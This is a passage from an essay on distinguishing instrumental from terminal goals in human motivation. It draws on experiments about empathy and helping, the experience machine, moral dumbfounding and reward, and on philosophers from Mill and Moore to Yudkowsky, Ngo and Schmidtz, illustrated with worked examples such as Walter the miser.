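Cialdini and colleagues also criticised Batson's strategy of eliminating selfish goals one at a time. A woman who could easily leave Elaine might have stayed to avoid guilt. A student with a good excuse for failing the qualifying test might have tried hard at it because he wanted to end his own distress. Each experiment removes one selfish goal and leaves others in place, so people could have selfish reasons in every experiment, even if the reasons differ.

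Batson might reply that selfish motives should add up, so removing any of them should reduce helping at least slightly. But a motive can weaken considerably without changing anyone's decision, especially when nearly everyone is helping to begin with. An experiment that removed several selfish goals at once would be more convincing. People could refuse in secret, with a good excuse, and with reason to expect that they would soon forget the experience.

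This would still leave goals that the researchers had not considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some people may help because they believe God will punish them if they don't. A sealed envelope hides a refusal from Janet and the professor, but not from an all-knowing God. Researchers could check whether empathy has the same effect on people who do not believe in such a God.

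People might also want to follow the norms of their culture for the sake of following them. A woman who has learned that one should help people who are suffering might take Elaine's shocks because the norm requires it. Her ultimate goal would be neither Elaine's welfare nor her own. This is particularly hard to test, because following the norm and caring about Elaine would lead to the same action in almost every situation.

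People may also help out of habit. Someone whose parents praised her for helping when she was a child may keep helping when no praise is available, without any ultimate desire behind it. The elimination test makes this hard to distinguish from an ultimate desire to help the victim, because habits also persist after their original payoff has gone. Researchers would need to remove the benefit to the victim as well. A person who cares about Elaine should no longer want to take her place after learning that the shocks have stopped, while a person acting from habit might still offer.

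Batson and Shaw quote Sherlock Holmes's remark that when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. This reasoning is valid only if the true explanation was among those considered, and none of the experiments could show that it was. Batson and Shaw accept altruism only tentatively, until someone produces new evidence or a plausible new egoistic explanation. They also acknowledge that an investigator is unlikely to discover a goal without first suspecting it.

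They illustrate the method with two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. Suzie loves music, Frank has money, and one morning she is unusually attentive to him. Frank wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. At lunchtime her father gives her two concert tickets, and she walks past Frank and invites John. Frank concludes that she wanted to go to the concert.

Now suppose that Suzie had invited Frank. He could have ruled out the concert, leaving only her interest in him on his list of explanations. But she might have wanted to make John jealous, whether or not she admitted this to herself. Frank would keep misreading her until he thought of this possibility. He could then test it by seeing whether she was still as attentive when John was away.

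## The experience machine: inferring an end from a refusal

Batson's team could remove only one or two selfish goals at a time, because nobody can arrange a real situation in which helping brings the helper no benefit, though it is easy to imagine one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they desired. A user would float in a tank with electrodes on her head while scientists stimulated her brain so that she thought and felt she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether people should plug in for life, and expected most to say no.

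Nozick's later (1989) version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, removes several ordinary reasons for refusing to plug in. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay behind to help others. Once inside, people forget they made the choice, so they cannot spoil their pleasures by remembering that a machine produces them.

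Suppose Clara hears all this and still refuses. Her refusal supports an argument about her ends:

1. If pleasure were Clara's only terminal goal, she would want whatever she believed would bring her the most pleasure.
2. She believes that the machine would bring her the most pleasure.
3. She does not want to plug in.
4. So pleasure is not her only terminal goal.

The argument is valid, but it leaves open what else Clara wants. Nozick suggested that people want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Clara may never have thought about this. If someone had asked her last week why she sees her friends, she might have said that it makes her happy and had nothing to add, like Hume's man. If she turns down the machine, which offers her the same happiness without the friends,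 that answer would have left something out.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. This requires a further inference from what most people want to what is good for them. Most people value wealth, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but it doesn't follow that people who don't are mistaken. The argument about Clara's ends doesn't require this inference, but it does require that she believe what Nozick says about the machine.

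### Isolating an end in imagination

The British philosopher G. E. Moore had used imagination in a similar way in *Principia Ethica* (1903). To find out whether something is good in itself, he recommended imagining that it existed alone. He described two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and concluded that beauty must have some value besides the pleasure people take in it.

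Moore asked what is good, but the method also works for what people want. The father who runs his daughter's baseball team could imagine her playing happily for another coach while he spends every Saturday at the office, and then imagine coaching the team himself while she secretly hates it. If he prefers the second, he is probably wrong about why he coaches.

No experimenter could offer the father that choice. But he only has to say what he would choose, so if he flatters himself when he gives his reasons, he can do so here too. The test also works only if he accepts the story as told. The women who watched Elaine may have expected to keep worrying about her after they left, whatever the experimenters intended. Similarly, a person can read that a machine never breaks down and not believe it.

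### Reasons for staying out of the tank

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers put Nozick's original scenario to 79 people, and 16 per cent said they would plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 71 per cent of their participants refused.

Many of the refusers in Weijers's study had not accepted the scenario as described. About 34 per cent gave reasons that contradicted it, for example that the machine might malfunction. Weijers judged that another 10 per cent had overactive imaginations, because they said things like "the machine seems scary or unnatural". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this judgment unfair because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

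Of the 79 people, about 66 refused and 13 accepted. Even if we ignore both groups, which make up 44 per cent of the refusers, about 37 refusers remain, nearly three times the number who accepted. But the reasons people give may not be the reasons they refused. Someone might write "I want a real life" when she refused because the thought of the electrodes put her off.

Philosophers are no better than other people at accepting the story as told. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested both groups. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had rejected part of the story or added to it.

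Some philosophers think that people who refuse the machine are still pursuing pleasure. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the one to stay out of the machine. That may be how those desires began, but Clara could have grown fond of her friends because their company was pleasant and now want their company for its own sake. To show that she still wants it only for the pleasure, Silverstein would need evidence of an unconscious desire that overrides what she knowingly chooses.

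A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. People put off the dentist because they dread the visit, even though they would suffer less in the long run if they went. Clara may similarly dread the moment of plugging in, although Nozick tells her to ignore it. In that case, pleasure could be her only end, and she would be bad at pursuing it.

### People who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard, then a philosophy graduate student, suspected that people refuse the machine because they don't want to give up the life they have. In 2010, he tested this by reversing the story. A stranger tells you that you have been in an experience machine all your life by mistake, and asks whether you want to go back to your real life. If you stay, he will erase your memory of the conversation. *a response to experience machine* (2022), a blog post, notes that the reversal also removes the worry about abandoning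 people who depend on you.

About 24 students answered each of three versions. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose to unplug when the stranger told them nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when he said they were really millionaires in Monaco.

If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, more people should have chosen to leave the machine, especially when their real life was in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that the refusals Nozick expected come from status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are just because they are that way. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation, adds that people avoid risk, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

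But Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed story has the opposite bias, because the machine is now the status quo. A person who wanted only pleasure and preferred the familiar would have no obvious reason to leave for a life she knew nothing about. Yet more than half the students chose to leave. Some may have hoped that real life would be more fun, but this can't explain the roughly three who chose prison, unless they were joking.

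People can also want to keep the life they have as an end. Suppose Clara refuses the machine because she loves her friends and would not swap them for equally pleasant company. If she had met them in the machine, she would refuse to leave it for the same reason. Her choices would look like status quo bias in De Brigard's study, but she would be acting out of love for her friends rather than from bias or a desire for pleasure. His results are therefore better evidence against the claim that people want contact with reality than against the claim that they want something besides pleasure.

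### What is best for Boris

Weijers tried to write a version that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked 82 people to ignore the effects on Boris's family and friends and say what would be best for Boris himself. The machine was chosen by 54.5 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for Nozick's version.

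Weijers and Nicholls (2018) conclude from studies like these that, with a cleaner scenario, those who prefer reality are no longer a vast majority. They also conclude that a love of reality is not the best explanation of why people refuse Nozick's offer, since changing the status quo makes such a large difference to their answers.

Rowland replied that Boris's machine offers him a much more enjoyable life, so people who care about both pleasure and reality might well choose it. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people. This time 73 chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey didn't offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, but only one of the 73 said they would have chosen it.

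These results fit together if people trade pleasure against reality. Suppose Clara scores a life from 0 to 10 for how pleasant it is and adds three points if it is real. A life in the machine scores 10. Her ordinary life scores 11 (8 + 3), so she refuses to plug in. If she were already in the machine, she would stay if her real life were in prison (2 + 3 = 5) and leave if it were in Monaco (9 + 3 = 12). She would recommend the machine to Boris if his real life would be only moderately pleasant (5 + 3 = 8). If it would be as pleasant as life in the machine (10 + 3 = 13), she would recommend reality.

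A person who chooses the machine may still want contact with reality for its own sake. But Rowland's result shows only that people give reality some weight, because even a slight preference can decide between two equally happy lives. De Brigard's students were no more willing to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for a life they knew nothing about, which is odd if they were comparing how pleasant the lives would be. However, the groups were too small to detect a modest difference.

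Boris's case also differs from Clara's because people who say what is best for Boris are judging his well-being. Some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. Löhr notes that other researchers have taken this as evidence of bias, but the two answers can be consistent. Clara may think that she would be better off in the tank and still want to be with her friends.

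Most of Rowland's participants explained that reality matters in itself. If this is one of their ends, they could state it as soon as someone asked the right question, just as the commuter who takes the river road for the view could. The thought experiment may have helped them notice an end they had never mentioned, but it gives little reason to think they were unable to state it.

### Julie and Mark

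People sometimes stick to a moral verdict even after someone has answered all their reasons for it. In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one of their stories, Julie and Mark are a brother and sister on holiday in France who decide it would be fun to make love. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

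At first, 80 per cent of the students said this was wrong. The interviewer reminded those who mentioned inbreeding that the couple had used contraception, and told those who said Julie and Mark would get hurt that nobody had. By the end, 68 per cent still condemned the couple, and many said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Jonathan Haidt concluded that people reach such verdicts through quick feelings such as disgust, and look for reasons afterwards.

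The page *Moral Dumbfounding* describes a later study by Haidt and Björklund in which people had to do another mental task while being interviewed. They were more often at a loss for reasons, but their verdicts did not change. This suggests the verdicts did not depend on finding reasons during the interview, though people could have had reasons they were too busy to put into words.

This looks like Nozick's argument applied to harm. If the students condemned incest only because it hurts people, they should have dropped their objection once they accepted that nobody got hurt. They did not, so they must have objected to something else. But the argument again depends on whether they believed the story.

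Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's claims were from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the couple would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

They then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the couple. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 still expected the sex to have bad consequences, so they had a reason but had stopped mentioning it. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would occur.

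Finally, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students to find anyone who was truly dumbfounded. Such a person would condemn Julie and Mark while believing both that they did no harm and that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four students met these conditions, and after further interviews only one still did.

Others may have accepted that nobody got hurt but objected to the risk. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home safely. In its version of the story, the couple are first cousins. In the first experiment, people who saw a greater risk of harm in the sex judged it more severely, with a correlation of 0.64. But a later experiment also measured disgust, which correlated more strongly with the verdict (0.80) than perceived risk did (0.61).

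Stanley and colleagues tested whether thinking about risk affects the verdict. They asked some people to read about three ways the couple could have caused harm, such as their family finding out, and others to read about three harmless differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland. On a scale of wrongness from 1 to 7, the first group rated the act 5.04 and the second rated it 4.57. So risk was a reason for at least some people, but this small difference doesn't show that it accounted for most of their disapproval.

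### Agreeing with a reason and acting on it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that people can agree with a reason that never moved them. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend John remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is a good reason to stay at home, but it wasn't why Pat didn't want to go. Similarly, a student who condemns incest may agree that it could do harm without having condemned it for that reason. Royzman and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people may expect the couple to suffer because those people have already decided that the act is wrong.

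In their largest study, McHugh and colleagues gave the story to 502 people online. When challenged, 88 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", and 125 said there was nothing wrong. Yet 66 of these 125 had endorsed a belief that Royzman and colleagues would count as a reason for condemning the couple, either that harm was likely or that breaking moral rules is wrong in itself. Endorsing such a belief is therefore poor evidence that it explains anyone's verdict.

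McHugh and colleagues set a stricter standard, excluding people only if they had both endorsed the reason and mentioned it when explaining their verdict in their own words. This left 294 people, of whom 52, or 18 per cent, were dumbfounded. When they also required people who appealed to harm to object to boxing and contact sports before excluding them, the figure was 69 out of 345, or 20 per cent. The sports test is too strict, because a person can accept risks in a game and still object to them in a family, but it barely changes the percentage.

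Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the original interviews suggested. It also occurs outside the West. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that 17 per cent of 42 Chinese students and 18 per cent of 181 Indian participants could not give a reason for condemning the couple. Among the Indian participants, 26 per cent could not say why it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, so dumbfounding is not confined to sexual taboos.

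Some of these people may have reasons that are hard to express. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often dumbfounded when explaining what was wrong with a person's character than when explaining what was wrong with a harmless but offensive act. Perhaps some who condemn Julie and Mark object to what the act suggests about their character, and struggle to explain why because the interviewer asks only about the act.

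Others may have no reason to find. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people learn by repetition to class taboo acts as wrong. When someone mentions incest, people usually call it wrong, perhaps look disgusted, and change the subject. A child who grows up with this could learn the verdict well without hearing a reason for it.

### A glass of juice

A judgement about strangers is not a want, so even true dumbfounding is weak evidence about a person's ends. Two other tasks in the original interviews come closer to Nozick's case. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the interviewer invited students to drink from a glass of juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sign away their souls after death. The researchers expected students to refuse both and be unable to explain why.

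Suppose Tom won't drink the juice. He may not believe the cockroach was sterile, in which case the interviewer failed to remove an ordinary reason. He may want to keep insects away from his food whether or not they would harm him, and this may be a terminal goal he has never had occasion to state. Or he may feel sick at the sight of the glass, so that his refusal is a reaction that serves no end.

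The interviewer could test Tom's beliefs by asking whether he would let a friend with a weak stomach drink the juice. The interviewer could also offer him a harmless pill that removes disgust, to find out whether he has an end or only a reaction. If Tom only feels sick, he has no reason to refuse the pill and may welcome it, as people with a fear of snakes may welcome a cure. If he wants to keep insects away from his food for its own sake, he has a reason to refuse, because without his disgust he would be more likely to drink the juice.

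Clara could face the same choice. Suppose the beings from another galaxy offer her a drug that would make her happy to plug in. If only dread keeps her out of the tank, the drug solves her problem. If she wants to be with her friends, she should refuse it for the same reason she refuses the machine.

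## The miser's money: whether means and ends can be told apart

Clara may first have seen her friends because she enjoyed their company, and only later have come to want their company for its own sake. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought the desire for money could change in the same way. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he observes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it will buy. Yet some people come to want to have money more than to use it, and they go on wanting more of it as they lose interest in the things it buys. Mill's explanation is that people associate money with the many things it has helped them get, until it becomes attractive in itself. He thought the same could happen with power, fame and virtue.

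Suppose Walter grew up poor and began to save because he dreaded an old age without food or a doctor. He is now 70 and rich, lives on porridge, and counts his savings every night. When his niece asks why he still saves, he says it is for his old age. That was once the reason he acted on. If he now wants the money for its own sake, he has an unstated end, and his answer, though sincere, is out of date.

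Mill was trying to show that people desire nothing except happiness, so he could not treat money as a separate end. He said money had become "part of the end", an ingredient of the miser's happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore called this "contemptible nonsense". Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither. Moore concluded that Mill had broken down the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's theory depended.

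Mill might answer that the ingredient is the pleasure of having money. But then Walter wants money as a means to that pleasure, much as a music lover wants a concert ticket. If he instead wants the money itself, happiness is not the only thing he desires. This is a problem for Mill's theory of happiness, but it doesn't cast doubt on his observation about misers.

### Motives that outlive their origins

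The American psychologist Gordon Allport thought that most adult motives develop as the miser's does. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937), he argued against psychologists such as William McDougall, who traced every adult motive to a few instincts, and against psychoanalysts, who traced them to sex. He agreed that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but thought the new motives no longer depend on the old ones, as a tree no longer depends on its seed. He called this independence functional autonomy.

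In one of his examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. In another, a young mother looks after a baby she did not want, partly because she fears what the neighbours will say, and she comes to love the child. Years later he is a criminal who drains her savings. She stands by him even though the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, so her old concern about their opinion would be a reason to stop.

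Allport also included behaviour that serves no end. After a researcher put a sticky solution on rats' ears, the rats began to clean their ears more. They were still doing it a month after the experiment began, when a microscope showed no irritation. Molluscs that burrow with the tide kept up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory. Allport's other examples include tics, stammering and phobias. A man with a phobia of trains does not want to be afraid of them, so a behaviour can outlast its original cause without becoming something the person wants.

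McDougall had objected that if means could turn into motives, people should feel the strongest urge to do what they have practised most, yet nobody feels a strong urge to get dressed. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver usually just wants to get somewhere. Interests such as art and science last because nobody can ever complete them. Walter's saving fits this pattern, since he can always have more money.

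Allport's everyday examples have no comparison group. Woolley and Fishbach used one in *It's about time* and found that people became more interested in a task if they received a bonus for it sooner. In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) then tested whether the interest lasted after the money stopped. They asked 58 Chinese students to read an extract from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. Half were to receive a 5-yuan bonus straight afterwards, and half three days later.

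All the students came back after three days to read another extract. Those who had already received the bonus knew that no more money was coming, while the others were about to get theirs. The students who had been paid rated their interest at 5.18 on a seven-point scale, and those still waiting rated theirs at 4.41. If the students had cared only about the money, those still waiting should have been more interested.

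The evidence is weak. With 29 students in each group, the difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). Nobody in the second session had read without a bonus, so the difference might have arisen because waiting for the money made the others enjoy the book less. An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues is evidence against this explanation, because students who got no bonus gave lower ratings than those who were waiting for one, though that difference could have been due to chance. More seriously, six of the seven questions were about interest and enjoyment. Like Maya with her puzzles, the students may have learned to enjoy reading the book without making it one of their ends.

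Rewards can also have the opposite effect. In a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, children who liked drawing drew less after receiving an award for it, when they did not expect another. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, suggest that the award gave the children a second purpose, which weakened the link in their minds between drawing and expressing themselves. An activity can therefore gain or lose appeal depending on what has accompanied it.

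### The value of an outcome and the value of an action

These examples rely on an intuitive idea of wanting something for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, proposed a more exact version in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). He describes an ideal decision-maker who gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The expected utility of an action A is

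EU(A) = sum over all outcomes O of U(O) × P(O | A)

where U(O) is the utility of outcome O and P(O | A) is the probability of O if the person does A.

Suppose a man's sister has pneumonia. He thinks she has a 0.9 chance of living if he gives her penicillin and a 0.3 chance if he does not. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, giving the penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Terminal values are the utilities of outcomes, and instrumental values depend on those utilities and on the person's beliefs about what leads to what.

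Walter's saving can illustrate the difference. Suppose that at 50 he values being looked after in old age at 10 and eating well at 1. He thinks he has a 0.9 chance of being looked after if he saves and a 0.4 chance if he spends his money on good dinners. Saving is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and spending is worth (0.4 × 10) + 1 = 5, so he saves.

Then his town opens a free nursing home, and he comes to believe that he has a 0.9 chance of being looked after whether or not he saves. Saving is still worth 9, but spending is now worth (0.9 × 10) + 1 = 10, so he should start buying dinners. He cares about his old age and about eating well as much as before, but saving used to add 5 (9 − 4) to the expected value of his care, and now it adds nothing.

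If Walter also wants money for itself, we can add 3 to the value of saving. This is what happens:

| | Value of saving | Value of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only care and good dinners, before the home opens | 9 | 5 |
| Wants only care and good dinners, after it opens | 9 | 10 |
| Also wants money for itself, before it opens | 12 | 5 |
| Also wants money for itself, after it opens | 12 | 10 |

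Before the home opens, he saves in either case. Afterwards, he goes on saving only if he wants the money for itself.

A terminal value can still be outweighed. The man with the sick sister would not save her if doing so caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. This doesn't mean he wants her to live only as a means to something else. In Yudkowsky's scheme, an outcome includes everything that follows from an action, so her recovery followed by the end of the world is a different outcome from her recovery alone, and has a very low utility.

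The scheme also explains what is wrong with one argument for egoism. Suppose a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, and a philosopher says she must have done it for the feeling of importance she attached to that decision. Yudkowsky replies that this confuses the value of an action with the value of an outcome. Her choice had the highest expected utility for her, but this does not show that she wanted a feeling, since she may have wanted her son to live.

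In the simplest version of the scheme, actions lead directly to outcomes and there are no instrumental goals. Instrumental goals appear when a planner takes a shortcut. If money regularly leads to good things, it saves effort to aim for money first and decide how to use it later. But shortcuts sometimes fail. A person who wants to drive to a shop needs to get into the car, but wouldn't tear off its door with a steam shovel to do so. An ideal planner would notice when a shortcut no longer worked and abandon it.

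Yudkowsky suspects that the brain does not keep means and ends clearly apart, or store the whole history of how someone came to value a thing. He concludes that people don't know their own values and can discover them only through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". Another explanation of Walter's behaviour, then, is that he has no new end and may not have noticed that a useful short cut has stopped being useful.

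### Testing the miser

If Walter saves only because he believes he will need the money, he should lose interest in saving when he stops believing it. His niece could show him that the nursing home will take him free of charge. But he may say he agrees with her and still be afraid of going hungry.

She could also ask how much money he wants. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes experiments by Christopher Hsee and his colleagues in which people could earn chocolates by interrupting pleasant music with an unpleasant sawing noise. They knew they could not take any chocolates home. Those who had to make the noise only 20 times per chocolate earned an average of 10.7 and ate 4.3.

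In a second experiment, people earned jokes. A computer then showed them all their jokes within three minutes, so those who earned too many did not have time to enjoy each one. The best number was about 6.6. People earned an average of 11.3, but those who had first thought about how many they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier. In *Overearning*, Hsee and his colleagues call it mindless accumulation when people work until they are tired instead of until they have enough. If people had wanted a large collection of jokes for its own sake, thinking about the number should not have made such a difference.

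*Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) describes a related experiment in which points that people could exchange for something else changed which option they chose, for example by making a poor option look better than it was. People can therefore pursue worthless points because they are confused about what they will get, without wanting the points for their own sake. Walter may be making a similar mistake, although a few minutes of earning jokes is very different from a lifetime of saving.

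Another approach is to offer Walter a substitute. His niece could propose a guaranteed lifetime income that covers everything he needs, in return for his savings. If he only wants security and trusts the guarantee, he should accept. She could also offer to exchange his gold coins for the same amount in a bank account. If he refuses the income but accepts the account, he wants to be wealthy and does not care about the coins themselves.

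If the miser refuses every substitute for his coins, he may still not value them as an end. He might keep them because his father earned them, much as Rudolph values his wedding ring because of his marriage. People also refuse substitutes for a means when they think nothing else would work as well.

The niece could also look at what Walter does after achieving his original aim. At 70, he still saves, though he has more than enough for his old age. Allport would take this as evidence of a new motive, but researchers who study learning interpret similar behaviour differently. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) describes a standard test in which an animal eats a food until it is full. If it then stops working for that food, the food was its goal. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, researchers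 conclude that an animal is acting from habit if it keeps working for a reward that has lost its value.

Allport cites rats that learned a task because they were hungry and often kept doing it when they were full. But many other studies have found that animals' actions do not become habits even after long training. Still, Walter may be saving only from habit, like someone who keeps helping because her parents once praised her for it. Mill wrote that people can go on doing something from habit when they no longer desire it.

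One way to tell a habit from an end is to see what a person does when the usual action stops working well. Someone with an end will look for other ways to achieve it, whereas a habit ties a person to a routine. Suppose Walter has always put his spare coins in a jar, and inflation starts to reduce their value. If he studies interest rates and moves the money into bonds, the goal of having wealth is guiding his plans. If he keeps filling the jar, he may be acting from habit.

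If Walter passes all these tests, we can reasonably conclude that he wants money for itself, unless he has another end that nobody has thought of, such as being richer than his brother.

### Genes, spinach and employees

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that dividing goals into instrumental and terminal ones is a mistake. He compares goals to genes. Suppose we called some genes instrumental because they help an organism reproduce, and others terminal because the organism passes them on for their own sake. We might call the genes for chlorophyll terminal, since plants depend on them so heavily that these genes rarely change. We could then correctly predict that other genes would evolve in ways that helped pass on the chlorophyll genes.

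But no genes are terminal. The genes for chlorophyll evolved early, and many later genes work only in combination with them. A plant with different genes might do just as well, but it is hard for a replacement to evolve without disrupting everything else.

Ngo thinks that human values develop in much the same way. People begin with a few early goals and find strategies for achieving them. Some of these strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. We can describe the result by saying which goals override others and which are easiest to replace. On this view, once we have said that Walter began to save because he wanted security, and that saving is now so firmly established that it overrides his comfort, there is no further question about whether money has become a terminal goal.

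One reply was that instrumental goals depend on beliefs in a way that terminal goals do not. Someone who eats spinach only because they think it is healthy may stop if they learn that it isn't, while someone who eats chocolate because they like it needs no such belief. An instrumental goal can also be mistaken because the belief behind it is false. If spinach is bad for you, wanting it for your health is a mistake, but a liking for chocolate cannot be mistaken in this way.

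Another reply was that Ngo's account, taken as a complete theory, makes false predictions. If strategies regularly turned into goals, people should come to love the jobs they do for money, but many never do. Some goals also don't begin as strategies, since people love some things the first time they try them, with no particular purpose in trying them. These cases are compatible with a more modest version of Ngo's account, on which strategies only sometimes turn into goals.

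A third reply compared goals to the staff of an organisation. A founder hires people, who hire others, and a manager can usually dismiss anyone who stops being useful. But some employees become hard to dismiss, and a founder may retire or lose control. Similarly, a goal can outlast its usefulness, or even displace the goal it was meant to serve. This explains Walter's behaviour as well as Ngo's account does, but keeps the distinction between means and ends, because most goals still serve other goals.

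This reply also raised the question of whether such changes are good. A small charity might grow into a company that cares mainly about profit and publicity. Its founders would have had good reason to prevent this if they could have done it without giving up anything else. Ngo is more hopeful. He thinks new goals can satisfy the old ones while going far beyond them, and that people should look for compromises that preserve the most important parts of each.

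Ngo's description leaves out whether someone wants a goal for its own sake, which is different from how much power the goal has over other goals. A woman with diabetes may give up almost anything else to get insulin, but lose interest in it the day doctors cure her. She may also play chess purely because she likes it, and happily give up a game to go to dinner. Insulin has far more power over her life, even though chess is what she wants for its own sake. If we knew only which goals she usually put first, we could not predict what she would do after the cure.

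### Choosing an end in order to have one

Ngo's claim that people acquire new goals because of old ones is more plausible. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) explains how this happens while keeping the distinction between means and ends. He describes Kate, a teenager who very much wants a career but has no idea which one. She decides to become a surgeon, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

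Schmidtz calls Kate's original aim a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because it is the goal of acquiring other goals. He distinguishes it from a constitutive end, which is a way of achieving something more general. For someone who wants exercise, for example, a two-mile run is itself the exercise. Kate's medical training isn't a way of choosing a career in this sense, because she has already chosen one.

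Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing a goal can differ from her reason for pursuing it. Even if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, she need not be pursuing it as a means to having one. He gives his own writing as an example. Learning to love writing may have helped him get a job at a university, and he may have known that it would. But it doesn't follow that he writes only to further his career, and he might well want to go on writing after he retires.

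Kate's original goal of finding a career also disappears once she has achieved it, but this gives her no reason to give up surgery. If she wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, by contrast, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. She may still value having a career, even though she no longer needs to look for one.

We can check whether Kate now wants surgery for itself by offering her a substitute. If she only wants a career, she should be willing to exchange surgery for an equally secure and absorbing career in law. If she refuses because she wants to operate on people, her teenage goal no longer explains what she is doing. Schmidtz accepts that some people still pursue their careers as a means to something else. Whether people keep their original reasons is a question about psychology, which we cannot answer from the definitions of these goals.

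Schmidtz uses the same idea to ask how a person could have reasons for all of their ends. People start with survival as an end, by instinct. Finding things to live for strengthens their will to survive, so they have a reason to find some. Once they have them, survival is also a means of pursuing them. Walter's money changed in the opposite direction, from a means to an end.

This is the kind of circle that the regress argument could not rule out. But it does not remove terminal goals, because Kate still pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz claims that she also had a reason to adopt that goal. He presents this as a way that people's ends could develop, and says it is hard to know whether everyone's ends develop this way.

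The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that nobody could choose all of their ends from nothing. As Schmidtz reports, Frankfurt thought people cannot ask how they should live unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz adds that people can outgrow these early concerns, as they outgrow childhood.

Frankfurt also suggested to Schmidtz that a desire to avoid boredom could lead people to find things to live for, as the desire to survive does. Terminal goals can therefore be useful to the people who have them, even though people don't pursue them for their usefulness. Walter is lonely, and his savings may give him something to do every evening. He needn't save for that reason, but if his niece talked him out of saving, he might have little left to do.

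### One decision and a whole life

The distinction between means and ends works best when it describes what someone wants at a particular time. We can ask whether Walter, as he is now, would still want the money if he believed it would bring him nothing else. This question usually has an answer, even if neither he nor his niece knows it. It may not have one if his wishes are too vague, as with the man who wants a change but has nothing specific in mind.

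The distinction can also be a matter of degree, because people often want something for more than one reason. In the numerical example, before the nursing home opened, saving was worth 5 to Walter for the care it made more likely and 3 for the money itself. We could say that five-eighths of his wish to save was instrumental and three-eighths was terminal. Real motives are unlikely to add up so neatly, but someone can still want a thing partly for its own sake.

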